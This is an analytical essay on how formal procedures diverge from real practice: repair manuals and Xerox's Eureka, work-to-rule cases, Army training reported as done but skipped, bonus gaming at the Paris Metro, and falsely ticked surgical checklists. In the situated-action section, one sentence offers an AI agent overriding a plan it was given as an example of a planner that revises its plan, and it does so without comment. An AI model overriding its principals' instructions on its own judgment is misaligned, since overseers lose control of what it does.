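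The psychologist Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, a founder of the tradition she was criticizing, objected in *Situated Action* (1993). They took advocates of situated action to be claiming that planning and mental representation are irrelevant to everyday activity, and that symbolic models cannot capture people's rapid interaction with a changing world. They rejected both claims. A symbolic model is a program that stores and manipulates symbols standing for things in the world, and it can make a plan, act on it, take in new information and revise the plan. People who depart from their first plan may therefore still be planning.

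The toner repair fits this description well. The technician had a goal and a set of possible causes, eliminated those causes by testing, and then tried the one remaining action. The user's remark was new information, which the technician used to revise the explanation. A model of planning with feedback could include all of these steps, and nothing in the story shows that the technician was doing something else.

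Some of the replies were more about the mind than about plans. In *Situated Action*, Clancey (1993) accused Vera and Simon of a category error for treating structures in the brain as similar in kind to the symbols people write and read. A program's representations are stored descriptions that a person wrote and can interpret. Clancey argued that representations in the brain are neither fixed nor written in any language, so a symbolic model may describe behavior well without showing how the brain produces it.

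Suchman also published a response in the same issue of the journal *Cognitive Science*. Her thesis already contained one good answer, because it calls plans derivative, which is a weaker claim than calling them irrelevant. *Situated cognition*, a philosophical assessment of the dispute, accepts that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the claims but argues that they overlooked a reading of the arguments that may contain a revolutionary insight. It traces the debate to old puzzles in philosophy and psychology.

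A reader can accept much of what both sides say about repair manuals. Vera and Simon's planner works because it can take in new information and revise its plan. That planner could be a technician or an AI agent that overrides a plan it was given. With a printed decision tree, new information can change the next step only at the branches its writers included. Suchman calls it an "intractable problem" to settle in advance what instructions will mean for action in a particular situation. Modeling a technician's reasoning after a repair does not show that Xerox could have written that reasoning down beforehand.

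### Eureka

Xerox eventually changed the official guidance to include what technicians had worked out. This is the opposite of recoupling, in which an organization changes practice to match a procedure it had kept for show.

The project began as another attempt at an expert system. Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*, recount that field observations changed its purpose. Technicians needed little help with known problems, which the manual already covered. They needed help when no standard solution seemed to apply, and in those cases they often invented their own. But according to destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally*, a solution might reach only the ten or fifteen people around a water cooler, although Xerox had 24,000 service technicians.

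In France in 1992, the researcher Olivier Raiman found that technicians were unwilling to share their tips because Xerox judged each district's performance against the others. A technician who helped another district could make his own look worse. But Raiman noticed that they kept telling war stories, which suggested they did want to share.

The resulting database, Eureka, stored each tip as a problem, a cause and a solution. Technicians wrote the tips, and experts checked them before they entered the database. Cox reports that contributors were unpaid and wrote tips out of professional pride. An entry for the toner story would list extremely light copies as the problem, a bottle refilled with toner for a different machine as the cause, and replacing the toner as the solution.

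As Cox retells the developers' own history, Xerox's French division pioneered Eureka, while managers in the United States doubted that technicians knew anything worth recording. In Canada, the researchers passed it from user to user on floppy disks without approval. When managers finally accepted Eureka, they rushed to deploy it everywhere and cut short the process through which technicians had helped shape it.

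Xerox Europe won an industry award for Eureka at the end of 1999. *Eureka!* (2000), a news item about the award in the journal *Work Study*, reports that the system cut the cost of parts and engineers' time by 10 percent, and shortened repairs by 5 percent when technicians used it for diagnosis.

These figures probably came from Xerox, and they are hard to interpret because technicians chose when to consult Eureka. A simple comparison with other repairs would understate Eureka's benefit if technicians used it mostly for difficult faults, and overstate it if they used it mostly for faults they already recognized. Xerox also had reasons to publicize a success. Cox found that a public relations firm had advised the company to repair its image by promoting research at PARC, and that the company later offered the database technology for sale. He accepts that Eureka worked and saved money, but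 his criticism is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

Cox's larger complaint is that the database left out much of what Orr had found. Eureka held technical fixes, while war stories also covered how to deal with customers and the quirks of individual machines. An entry about toner would help the next technician with that fault but not teach anyone how to get a user to mention what he had done. In a study of technicians using a tip-sharing tool, Orr found that it worked well for providing information and less well for sharing it. To contribute, a technician had to draw a general lesson from experience, write it down and send it to others for review. Nobody involved in the design, including the technicians, had expected this to be hard. As the collection grew, users also complained of redundant tips.

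Orr had tried supporting the conversations directly. In a project in Denver, he gave technicians radios so that they could talk while working at different sites, but withheld them from managers to prevent surveillance. According to Orr's account, which Cox quotes, once radios had become a goal in themselves, it seemed reasonable to pay for them by employing fewer of the technicians they were meant to connect.

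### Telling a useful departure from a harmful one

A working copier isn't enough to show that a departure from the manual was sound. In the toner repair, the copies were good before anyone understood why. If the technician had left then, the user might have refilled the new bottle from the same wrong supply, and the fault would have returned. A departure is safer to repeat when the technician can explain why it worked and other technicians have had a chance to object. Technicians could explain and object informally when they told war stories, and formally through Eureka's review.

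The risk of skipping a step also depends on what the step is for. Most steps in a diagnostic tree exist to find a fault, so a technician who wrongly skips one will usually just lose some time. Other steps guard against rare events, so skipping them many times without harm is little evidence that skipping them is safe. Orr describes early copiers in which paper could catch fire. The designers fitted airtight covers so that the machine would stop and the fire would go out. This worked well unless someone opened the door to see why the machine had stopped, which was reasonable if they didn't know the door's purpose. The designers added an inner door to protect people who did this.

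A manual that gives only instructions makes these two kinds of step look alike. Moran and colleagues wanted to include the reasons for the steps, partly so that technicians could interpret what they found. The reasons would also help technicians judge which steps they can safely depart from based on experience and which they should depart from only with someone else's agreement.

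## Work-to-rule: what happens when staff follow every rule

Work-to-rule is industrial action in which staff follow the written rules exactly and do nothing beyond them. They stay at work, but the work slows, sometimes almost to a halt. This seems to suggest that organizations depend on their staff to depart from official procedures.

Work-to-rule slows work partly because staff stop using some of their unwritten knowledge, like that of the Xerox technicians. The rules also slow the work, partly because they are incomplete. For example, a rule may require a train driver to check the engine without specifying how long to look. Staff can then choose the slowest reading and delay the work while appearing to obey. Reynaud (2005), in *The Void at the Heart of Rules*, argues that better drafting cannot remove this incompleteness, because a rule has to be general to cover many cases.

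Rules can also conflict, as when one requires a thorough check and another requires a prompt departure. Even rules that are each reasonable may together take more time than staff have, since the person who adds a rule seldom has to find time for all the others.

### British Rail, 1972

In 1972 the British railway unions told their members to work to rule and to refuse to work overtime, Sundays or rest days. According to the case digest *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF (No 2)*, the railwaymen took some rules unreasonably literally, such as the requirement that a driver satisfy himself that his engine was in order. They ignored others, including a rule that they should make every effort to help the trains run and prevent avoidable delay.

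So the staff did not follow every rule, and it is hard to see how they could have without using judgment. A driver who spends an hour examining his engine breaks the rule about delay unless he needed the hour, and he can't work out whether he did from the instruction to examine the engine.

Hansard (1972) records that on May 2 the employment secretary, Maurice Macmillan, told Parliament he saw no need for further legislation on working to rule in nationalized industries. The government already had the Industrial Relations Act 1971, which it used to seek a compulsory ballot of railway workers. To get the ballot, it had to show that the workers were breaching their employment contracts, which ASLEF, the train drivers' union, denied.

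The Court of Appeal considered the parts of the campaign separately. The men had no duty to work on Sundays or rest days, so they could refuse, even if they meant to be obstructive. But they had a limited duty to work nine-hour shifts instead of eight-hour ones when the roster required it, so the overtime ban was a breach. The work-to-rule was also a breach.

Lord Denning, the senior judge, gave two arguments for this last conclusion, one of them about motive. "Wages are to be paid for services rendered, not for producing deliberate chaos," he said. He held that a man who joins with others to disrupt his employer's business breaks his contract, even if he can truthfully say he is only obeying the rule book.

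He also argued that one must read the rules reasonably, fit them together sensibly, and take account of how people have applied them in practice. Read this way, he said, they let the railway run efficiently and safely. A driver who takes too long over his engine has therefore misread the rule, and breaches his contract when he acts on the misreading.

The argument from motive is hard to reconcile with the ruling on Sunday work, where an obstructive purpose made no difference. Lord Justice Buckley relied on a narrower basis, an implied term in a commercial employment contract that an employee must not follow its wording while defeating its commercial purpose. He added that the employer still couldn't demand excessive hours or an unsafe system of work. This explains why a driver could refuse a Sunday shift but could not spend an unreasonable time on his checks.

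The ruling made the tactic riskier for unions. *Burgess and others v Stevedoring Services Limited*, a note by Thompsons, a law firm that acts for unions, explains that the ruling obliged them to meet onerous ballot and notice requirements even for action that would not normally seem to breach a contract.

Denning's second argument also affects what counts as decoupling. If the usual reading of a rule is the correct one, the railwaymen were following the rules before the dispute, and the gap between rules and work opened only when the work-to-rule began. This argument works well for a rule that leaves something open, such as how long to examine an engine, but less well when a rule gives a measurement and staff ignore it.

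### Telephone technicians at Verizon

Some of the rules that technicians at the US telephone company Verizon revived in 2003 were of this more exact kind. Labor Notes' *Working to Rule Builds Pressure from Within* describes how two unions chose to work to rule instead of striking, partly because Verizon had lined up 30,000 managers and replacement workers to do installations and repairs during a strike. The unions kept their members at work while threatening to walk out, so Verizon had to keep paying for these preparations.

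Technicians who installed and repaired lines had a good deal of freedom in how they did a job, and they often disregarded company rules to finish quickly. During the campaign they did the following:

- Each morning they spent 20 minutes checking their trucks, with one technician operating the lights and lift while another inspected them.
- They refused to take out a truck that lacked the right signs for work in manholes and near highways.
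- They made all five of the contacts the company wanted with each customer: a call beforehand, an introduction, an update, a goodbye and a call the next day. If the fault was far from the customer's home, they drove there to give the update and then drove back.
- They would not climb fire escapes, borrow a customer's ladder or work in dim light.
- When running cable up a building, they fixed a D-ring every 18 inches, as the company suggested. On brick walls they had often skipped this, because it meant fetching a special hammer.

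The truck check alone took about 4 percent of an eight-hour day, but the rules also had benefits. Signs and cones protect people working near traffic, and the D-rings were part of doing the job properly. Technicians usually worked faster partly because they took risks or did rougher work, so counting only the lost minutes would leave out what customers and technicians gained when the rules were followed.

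Some of the delay came from union instructions rather than company rules. A union fact sheet told members never to use their own judgment, and on slightly tricky jobs technicians called a manager and waited for him to arrive. Indoor staff found it harder to work to rule because the company scheduled and supervised every minute of their time, so they put picket signs by their desks instead. The tactic seems to have depended on how much discretion staff had to withdraw.

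A Verizon technician and shop steward wrote the article, and she gives no figures for how much work the campaign delayed. The unions won what the article calls a "defensive victory", but they were also running demonstrations, advertisements and a campaign among legislators, so the victory can't be credited to the work-to-rule alone.

### Measured effects in schools and factories

*Do Strikes and Work-to-Rule Campaigns Change Elementary School Assessment Results?* (Johnson, 2011) examines results from the tests that Ontario pupils take in Grades 3 and 6. Between 1998/99 and 2003/04, about 5 percent of the province's schools had a strike or lockout, and more than 10 percent had a work-to-rule campaign.

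Johnson found substantially lower results where teachers had worked to rule. The largest reductions were at disadvantaged schools in Grade 3 and at advantaged schools in Grade 6. Strikes were associated with large reductions at disadvantaged schools in both grades.

Johnson (2020), in *Disadvantaged students suffer from school strikes*, estimates that a ten-day strike lowered the proportion of pupils meeting the provincial standard in Grade 6 mathematics by 2.61 percentage points at a school where 12 percent of parents had some university education (the average was about 20 percent). The estimate was 4.1 points at a school where only 7 percent of parents did. These figures do not apply to work-to-rule, which does not reduce the days of instruction.

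*Industrial Actions in Schools* (Baker, 2011) explains that Ontario teachers who worked to rule typically stopped attending meetings, doing administrative work, and supervising trips and activities outside class. Their unions told them to arrive just before lessons and leave soon afterwards, which probably reduced extra help for pupils who were falling behind. The lower test results should not be attributed to teachers obeying rules too closely, because pupils were getting less of their teachers' work, including work that no contract had specified.

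The effects of the campaigns are also hard to separate from those of strikes. Baker found that a strike of ten days or more in Grade 6 reduced the growth in mathematics scores by 29 percent of the standard deviation across school cohorts. But teachers had worked to rule for 19 instructional days before one of the two long strikes behind this estimate and for 9 days before the other, so the campaigns may have caused part of the apparent effect of the strikes. Likewise, when a campaign ends in a strike, the strike may cause part of the apparent effect of the campaign.

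Baker also criticizes studies that compare schools with and without strikes, including earlier work by Johnson, because school boards that have disputes may differ in other ways. In Baker's own data, such a comparison showed almost no effect, but following the same cohorts from Grade 3 to Grade 6 showed a large one. Estimates of work-to-rule's effects may be just as sensitive to the method and could be biased in either direction.

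Work-to-rule can even halt the tests used to measure results. In 2015, as part of a campaign, Ontario's elementary teachers refused to take part in the provincial tests. According to ETFO Voice's *Working-To-Rule to Protect Our Union, Our Values and Our Profession*, the testing office responded within four days by postponing that year's tests indefinitely in all public elementary schools. The union called the refusal work-to-rule, though refusing to give a test is closer to a partial strike.

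A long labor dispute at Caterpillar, the construction machinery company, raised the question of whether it had made the machines worse. The company's contract with the United Auto Workers expired in September 1991, and the two sides did not sign a new one until early 1998. After a first strike ended in April 1992, the union's leaders began a campaign in which workers followed orders precisely and took no initiative.

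Mas (2007), in *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, could not inspect the workmanship, so he used the machines' later auction prices. His data covered more than 48,000 machines sold between January 1994 and September 2002. He compared the prices of US-made machines with those of machines of the same model and production year that Caterpillar built abroad and that sold in the same year. He then examined how the price difference changed for machines built during the dispute.

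US machines built in 1990 sold for almost 4 percent more than comparable foreign ones, but those built in 1991 sold for 2 percent less. Over the whole dispute, the relative price of US machines fell by about 5 percent. Appraisers rated these machines slightly lower, and buyers resold them about 30 percent more often. The average machine sold for about $80,000, so the discount was about $4,000 per machine, or at least $400 million across roughly 100,000 machines.

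The fall in price depends on matching machines by production year and year of sale, and a simpler model without this matching showed no fall. Mas argues that scarcity supported prices, because US plants also made fewer machines during the dispute. This is plausible, especially because appraisals, which scarcity should not affect, fell in both kinds of model.

The work-to-rule's contribution is much less clear. During a second strike, from June 1994 to December 1995, Caterpillar ran its plants with office staff, new hires, temporary workers and union members who crossed the picket line. Inexperience could have lowered quality, but Mas found a discount in almost every production year of the dispute, including years without a strike. The work-to-rule cannot explain the whole pattern either, because the price fell for machines built in 1991, before the campaign began.

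Krueger and Mas, in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, found that a Firestone plant in Decatur produced more defective tires during a labor dispute. Defects were particularly common around the time the company demanded wage concessions, and again when many replacement and permanent workers worked side by side. Resentment at the company's demands may help explain this pattern.

Another difficulty with attributing the lower quality to obedience is that some of the decline may have come from workers following Caterpillar's procedures less closely. Mas mentions careless painting and badly tightened bolts as ways workers could have made a machine worse, and the procedures presumably called for neither.

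### Does formal order depend on informal practice?

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used work-to-rule to argue that any formal order depends considerably on informal processes, which the formal scheme does not recognize and cannot create or maintain by itself. As one example, he wrote that workers at Caterpillar gave up the quicker procedures they had devised on the job and went back to the inefficient ones the engineers had specified.

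The idea is older than Scott's book. Reynaud quotes Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote in 1938 that formal organizations need informal ones to communicate, stay cohesive, and protect the integrity of the individual.

A good test of Scott's conclusion would have staff follow the rules literally while still working their usual hours, doing their usual voluntary tasks and wanting the work to succeed. None of these disputes comes close to that. The railwaymen also refused overtime and Sunday shifts, the Ontario teachers gave up activities outside class, and Caterpillar had strikes and replacement workers. The Verizon dispute is the nearest, because much of the slowdown came from technicians following rules they normally skipped, but nobody measured the effect of those rules separately.

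Even a slowdown caused only by following the rules would exaggerate how much an organization depends on rule-breaking in the long run, because managers have had no time to adjust. If Verizon's technicians always spent 20 minutes checking their trucks, the company would schedule fewer jobs, hire more people or shorten the check.

Scott's conclusion is more convincing if informal practice includes interpreting rules as well as breaking them. Denning's judgment supports this, because he treated the railwaymen's customary reading as part of the rules' meaning. The case does not show that organizations generally depend on staff breaking rules, since the railway could have depended heavily on its drivers' judgment even if none of them had ever broken one.

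### More required training than days

Adding up the time that the rules require avoids the problem of motive. In *Stifled Innovation?* (2002), Leonard Wong of the US Army War College reported that Army directives required company commanders, who lead perhaps 100 to 200 soldiers, to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days.

A commander who worked through the list in order would therefore run out of days with 41 days of training, or about 14 percent, still to do. This would happen even if the commander were entirely loyal and interpreted every rule in the most reasonable way. The shortage would be smaller if one exercise could satisfy two requirements, but the overlap would have to be considerable to eliminate it.

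Commanders therefore had to leave something out, and the directives did not specify what. In *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and his colleague Stephen Gerras described how officers dealt with this, drawing on discussions with officers around the Army. In effect, leaders decided which requirements their units would carry out to standard and which they would only report as done. Officers justified the false reports by saying that some requirements were pointless, that the real mission came first, or that they were protecting their soldiers' time.

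One officer said that in his unit, the most capable soldier in a nine-man squad took an online course nine times so that each member would have a certificate. To headquarters, all nine would have appeared trained. Many officers did not think of such reports as lies and used milder phrases such as "checking the box".

Wong and Gerras did not survey a random sample or audit training records, so these discussions show how officers explained the practice but not how common it was. The arithmetic is stronger evidence, because it implies that many of the reports were probably false if units reported completing everything.

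The false reports also help keep the shortage of time going. An official considering a new requirement sees that units have apparently completed all the existing ones and has little reason to think they lack time for another. Wong and Gerras recommended that the Army impose fewer requirements and accept reports of less than full compliance. Accepting such reports would at least let headquarters learn what commanders were leaving out, and perhaps object to some of their choices.

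### A productivity bonus in the Paris Metro

Repair staff at the Paris Metro also had to choose which tasks to do first, and a new bonus changed how they chose. Reynaud studied a workshop where 122 operatives maintained the trains' electronic and mechanical equipment. She interviewed managers and workers, observed three teams for two days each, and compiled monthly figures from 1992 to 2000.

Twice a week the workshop's logistics team issued a "debt sheet", which listed how many of each item the repairers had to finish before the next sheet. The repairers decided the order partly by custom, because the sheet listed only quantities. For example, if they saw parts due for a major service piling up on the shelves, they did those first. Another custom was to pick up an item before looking at its tag, so that nobody could select the easy jobs. New recruits learned the customs by working beside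 an experienced colleague for about six months.

In mid-1992 management introduced a bonus worth up to about 8 percent of salary. Half of it depended on how much work a team did and half on quality, which management measured by the backlog of items the team owed and by how many repaired items failed again within six months.

Managers calculated output by counting jobs and applying a single weight to all of a team's work, however long each job took. The shortest repair took half an hour, while maintaining some parts could take 13 hours. A team could therefore earn credit for anywhere from one job to 26 for the same 13 hours of work.

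Two of the three teams began to favor quick jobs. The control electronics team repaired single circuit boards before whole units. In the first year, from November 1992 to October 1993, its productivity was 11.3 percent above the level required for the maximum bonus. Its backlog and repeat failures were still low, so it received the full bonus.

Repeat failures then rose sharply, particularly because the equipment was old, and from May 1994 the team had a massive backlog. In the power electronics team, output and backlog rose together between April 1994 and April 1996. Reynaud infers that its members were choosing the easiest tasks, since the backlog would have fallen if they had spent the extra work on the items on the debt sheets.

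The third team maintained mechanical parts on a fixed schedule. Its members could not choose their tasks, and the bonus did not change which ones they did. This supports Reynaud's explanation, though the comparison involves only three teams. She observed the teams at work only from December 1994 to February 1995, so her account of the first year relies on interviews and output figures. She discussed her conclusions with management and the supervisor concerned, who accepted them after some changes.

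The quality half of the bonus was supposed to discourage hurried work, but a bad repair counted against a team only if the item failed within six months, and the Metro lines often kept repaired items in stock for longer than that. The control electronics team eventually had to stop favoring quick jobs because its backlog had become critical. The power electronics team kept favoring them until a new supervisor made it follow the bonus rules on quality as well as output.

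## Surgical checklists: ticked boxes and checks actually made

A surgical team usually has time to follow its safety checklist in full, unlike the Army commanders who had more required training than they had days to complete it. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the checklist in 2008, and many hospitals now keep sign-off records of whether teams complete it. Researchers have found that these records often differ widely from what teams do in the operating room. It is less clear whether this gap explains why the checklist appeared to halve deaths in its first large study but made no clear difference when hospitals across Ontario adopted it.

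The original list has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three pauses:

- At the sign-in, before anesthesia, the team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure and the marked site, and asks about risks such as allergies and blood loss.
- At the time-out, before the first incision, team members introduce themselves by name and role, confirm the patient, site and procedure again, and raise any concerns.
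- At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, the team counts the instruments and sponges, checks the labels on specimens and discusses the patient's recovery.

The designers hoped to prevent harm by using technical items, such as giving antibiotics, to catch omissions and non-technical ones, such as introductions, to make the team talk. Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013) draw this distinction between items in *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*. Reading the list aloud is also meant to make the team talk, and it lets everyone know whether the checks have been made. A nurse who silently confirms that the patient has had antibiotics has guarded against an omission, but the surgeon still doesn't know that the patient has had them.

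There are therefore three things to measure. Recorded completion is the proportion of checks that staff mark as done. Observed completion is the proportion that an observer sees them do. Fidelity is how fully and seriously staff do the checks, which for this checklist means doing them at the right time, aloud, and with the team listening.

### From eight hospitals to a whole province

The study that made the checklist famous, by Haynes and colleagues in 2009, covered eight hospitals in richer and poorer countries. After the hospitals introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients and complications from 11 to 7 percent. The study compared patients treated before and after the change but had no separate comparison group, so anything else that improved in the meantime would also look like an effect of the checklist.

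Health authorities adopted surgical checklists before a stronger test had been done. The WHO estimated that its checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide program within weeks. Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to use a checklist from September 2009 and to report their compliance publicly from July 2010.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this as a natural experiment. They asked the province's surgical hospitals when each had adopted a checklist, and could analyze 101 of them. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before adoption with one starting three months after.

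The hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the earlier periods and 106,370 in the later ones. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the rate of death in the hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent. The odds of death were 9 percent lower after adoption (odds ratio 0.91, 95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The complication rate went from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Neither change was statistically significant.

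If the checklist had reduced deaths as much as in the 2009 study, there would have been about 350 fewer deaths in the later periods. The adjusted rates imply about 64 fewer, with a confidence interval from roughly 150 fewer to a slight increase. The Ontario study is therefore strong evidence against a halving of mortality there, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Even a fall of 0.06 percentage points, if real, would save around 250 lives a year at Ontario's volume of surgery.

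The results for individual hospitals and complications also show little improvement. No hospital had a significant change in mortality. Six had significantly fewer complications, and three had significantly more. Of 17 specific complications, only unplanned returns to the operating room became significantly rarer, falling from 1.94 to 1.78 percent. Deep vein thrombosis and ventilator use became more common, perhaps because hospitals had changed how they recorded them.

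A separate study of children had a similar result. In *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario*, O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford (2016) compared 14,458 procedures from the year ending in September 2009 with 14,314 from the year ending in September 2011, at 116 hospitals. Complications occurred in 4.08 percent of children in the first year and 4.12 percent in the second, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.14). Some hospitals had adopted checklists before the end of the first year, which would have made any benefit harder to see. But more than a third of the hospitals in the study by Urbach and colleagues started in April 2010 alone, so this overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result.

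Across Ontario, hospitals' reported compliance with the checklist was 92 percent from April to June 2010 and never fell below 98 percent afterwards. At each hospital a checklist coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the list. The hospitals had to publish only how often their staff said they had used the checklist, whereas the disclosure rule for share buybacks made companies publish how many shares they had bought.

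Critics of the study, including Lucian Leape in an accompanying editorial, suspected that teams had not really made the checks. If so, Ontario was a case of policy–practice decoupling. If the teams did make the checks and patients fared no better, it was means–ends decoupling. The compliance figures would be the same in both cases.

### What observers saw

Urbach and colleagues did not watch any operations, so most of the evidence about what teams do comes from other sources. More than 90 percent of the Colorado hospitals that answered a survey said they had introduced the state's version of the checklist. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), trained observers then made 854 observations at ten hospitals without telling the teams. The observers were usually operating-room staff who would not arouse suspicion. Biffl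 and colleagues also describe a British study in which Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations at five hospitals.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, between video and sound recordings of 45 gynecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room and the boxes nurses ticked in the electronic records of the same operations. *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist* (Schwendimann, Blatter and colleagues, 2019) reports on 72 time-outs and 32 sign-outs that observers watched in person in Basel.

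| Place | Recorded completion | Observed completion | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | No figure for individual operations | Before incision, from 16% of operations (expected duration) to 95–99% (patient and procedure) | Physicians took an active part in 71% |
| Britain | 95% of operations | Team communicated all the information in 55% | Active participation in 73% |
| Copenhagen | 89% of items | 47% of items | 76% of those present had paused, on average |
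| Basel | No figure | 96–100% for nearly all time-out items; 22% of sign-outs done correctly | Team read the whole time-out list as intended in 87% |

The Copenhagen study is the clearest evidence that staff tick boxes for checks they haven't made. Nurses marked team introductions as done in 43 of the 45 operations, but the recordings showed them in only three. Nurses also marked 42 sign-outs as done, but the researchers found 36, so at least six had not taken place as the checklist required.

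However, the difference between 89 and 47 percent overstates how many checks the teams omitted, because Møller and colleagues counted an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the right point in the operation. Staff had checked the anesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but almost never said so. Staff also counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. These departures from the procedure matter less than skipping a check, though a sponge count done too early can miss a sponge used afterwards.

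Nurses also left boxes unticked for checks that the teams had made. The teams confirmed the patient's identity in all 45 operations, but nurses ticked the box in only 39. So the mismatch seems to come partly from careless record-keeping, and not only from a wish to appear compliant.

In Basel the teams introduced themselves in 99 percent of the time-outs, compared with 7 percent in Copenhagen and 30 percent in Colorado. Basel's staff may have been more diligent, but they could also see the observers, and openly acknowledged them in about a fifth of the observations. People often behave better when they know someone is watching, a tendency called the Hawthorne effect. At an African hospital that Aveling and colleagues visited, staff used the checklist in few operations when the observations began and in all of them by the last two days. The figures from Colorado, where the observers were discreet,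 and Copenhagen, where the cameras had been running for almost a year, are probably closer to ordinary practice.

Teams in Basel did the sign-out poorly even with visible observers, and larger studies show the same weakness. *Remote assessment of real-world surgical safety checklist performance* (Riley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2023) analyzed recordings of 7,243 operations at seven North American medical centers. Teams held a time-out in 98.4 percent of them but a debriefing at the end in only 62.3 percent.

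Recorded completion also depends on what counts as complete. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, collected records of 8,622 operations from 12 hospitals. Average compliance was 91 percent when they counted a section of the checklist as applied if staff had completed at least one item. It was 81 percent when they left out sections that hospitals had marked as partly applied. The hospitals' checklists ranged from 18 to 50 items, so full completion required more checks at some hospitals than at others.

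The most recent evidence comes from a Belgian study of 212 procedures on blood vessels between May 2021 and December 2022. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) again found that teams reported completing more of the checklist than recordings showed. According to *Mining the Gap*, a commentary by Turley and Brindle (2026), teams covered fewer items with an electronic checklist than with a paper one, but communicated about equally well. More experienced surgeons were less likely to complete the list, which suggests that unfamiliarity with it is not the main problem.

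### Why staff record checks they have not made

*Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) draws on interviews in 2011 with 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists in eight Canadian provinces. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not. Seventeen of them worked in Ontario, so the interviews provide some evidence about that province soon after public reporting began.

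One surgeon at an Ontario teaching hospital said that nurses were inclined to mark the checklist complete because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Another, in British Columbia, said that completing some part of the checklist was enough for it to count. Gagliardi and colleagues interviewed only 22 of the 607 physicians they invited, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. The interviews show how false records arise, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

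The surgeon's remark about managers fits Meyer and Rowan's account, in which an organization needs the procedure for people who do not see the work. The nurse who ticks the boxes is responsible for the record, but she can't complete the checklist without the surgeon's cooperation. Several interviewees described surgeons who refused or nurses who were reluctant to challenge them. If she leaves the boxes blank, she may have to explain the surgeon's refusal.

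Outside monitoring is only part of the explanation. The African hospital, which Aveling and colleagues call Mbile, did not monitor the checklist and imposed no penalty for leaving it blank. Nurses still ticked the box for team introductions every time, although no team ever made them. On one form, a nurse had recorded a specimen as correctly labeled while it was still inside the patient. The researchers suggest that the checklist made staff, who did not trust managers to treat them fairly, feel legally and professionally exposed, and that this encouraged them to make misleading records.

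Some of Mbile's checks were also impossible. The hospital had no surgical marker pens, yet the forms always recorded that someone had marked the site. It also had too few pulse oximeters, and an anesthetist explained that many patients would die if staff refused to operate without one. Staff could have recorded that the equipment was missing, but they ticked the box and hid a shortage that managers needed to know about, much as the Army's false training reports hid the shortage of training days.

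The two British hospitals in the same study had the equipment and regular audits, and staff who refused to take part could face disciplinary action. In every operation the researchers watched, teams used the checklist and filled in all the documents. But people were sometimes absent, distracted or dismissive during the checks, and they often did the sign-in after the patient was already under anesthesia. The audits generally did not cover how teams used the checklist, so they may have helped get it used without doing much to improve how well teams did the checks.

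Lack of time is a less convincing reason for skipping items in planned operations. In Copenhagen the three pauses typically took about three minutes in total, and the teams covered just under half of a 28-item list in that time. At that pace, the full list would take six or seven minutes, while the patient was in the room for more than two and a half hours. Emergencies leave less time, and Mbile's staff sometimes worked shifts of up to 36 hours.

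Getting everyone together is often harder. In Basel, most of the missed sign-outs happened because the surgeon or nurses had already left, or because the anesthetist was busy with the patient. An earlier sign-out would include the surgeon but might come before the nurses' final count. A hospital may have to change the order of work or split the sign-out into two parts, because telling staff to try harder will not create a time that suits everyone.

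Staff also skip items that seem pointless. Biffl and colleagues note that staff who work together every day may see no need for introductions, and that surgeons may see no need to discuss the critical steps of a routine hernia repair. They are sometimes right. But some surgeons at Mbile dismissed the identity check on the grounds that they never confused patients, even though the hospital had performed major operations on the wrong patients. Staff can skip this check many times without harm and wrongly conclude that it is useless, as with the rarely needed safety steps in a repair manual.

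Having team members share the job of leading the checklist may help. Gagliardi and colleagues cite a study in which each member led the part closest to their own job, instead of the surgeon leading all of it. Completion of all items rose from 54 to 97 percent, and the improvement persisted at 18 months.

### Other explanations for Ontario's result

Even if Ontario's teams ticked boxes without making the checks, something else may explain why patients did no better. The weakest explanation is probably the one some critics gave, that three months was too short for a new practice to take hold. Urbach and colleagues found similar results with longer periods, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late. The study of children left a year between its two periods and still found no improvement.

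Low death rates are a more plausible explanation for why the adult study found no large benefit, but the results for higher-risk patients count against it. About 60 percent of the study's procedures did not involve a hospital stay, and a fifth were eye operations, which few patients die from, so the checklist had few deaths to prevent. If this had hidden a large benefit, the benefit should have appeared among patients at higher risk. Yet deaths fell only from 1.71 to 1.58 percent among patients who stayed in the hospital, and from 4.51 to 4.12 percent among emergency patients. These relative reductions of 8 or 9 percent were about the same as for all patients, and neither was statistically significant.

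The study could also have missed benefits that don't show up in rates of death and common complications. Operations on the wrong patient or the wrong side, for example, are too rare to affect either rate much. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* describes time-outs observed at one hospital. Most lasted less than a minute, and teams stopped ten of them because of a safety concern. It isn't known how many of those patients would otherwise have come to harm.

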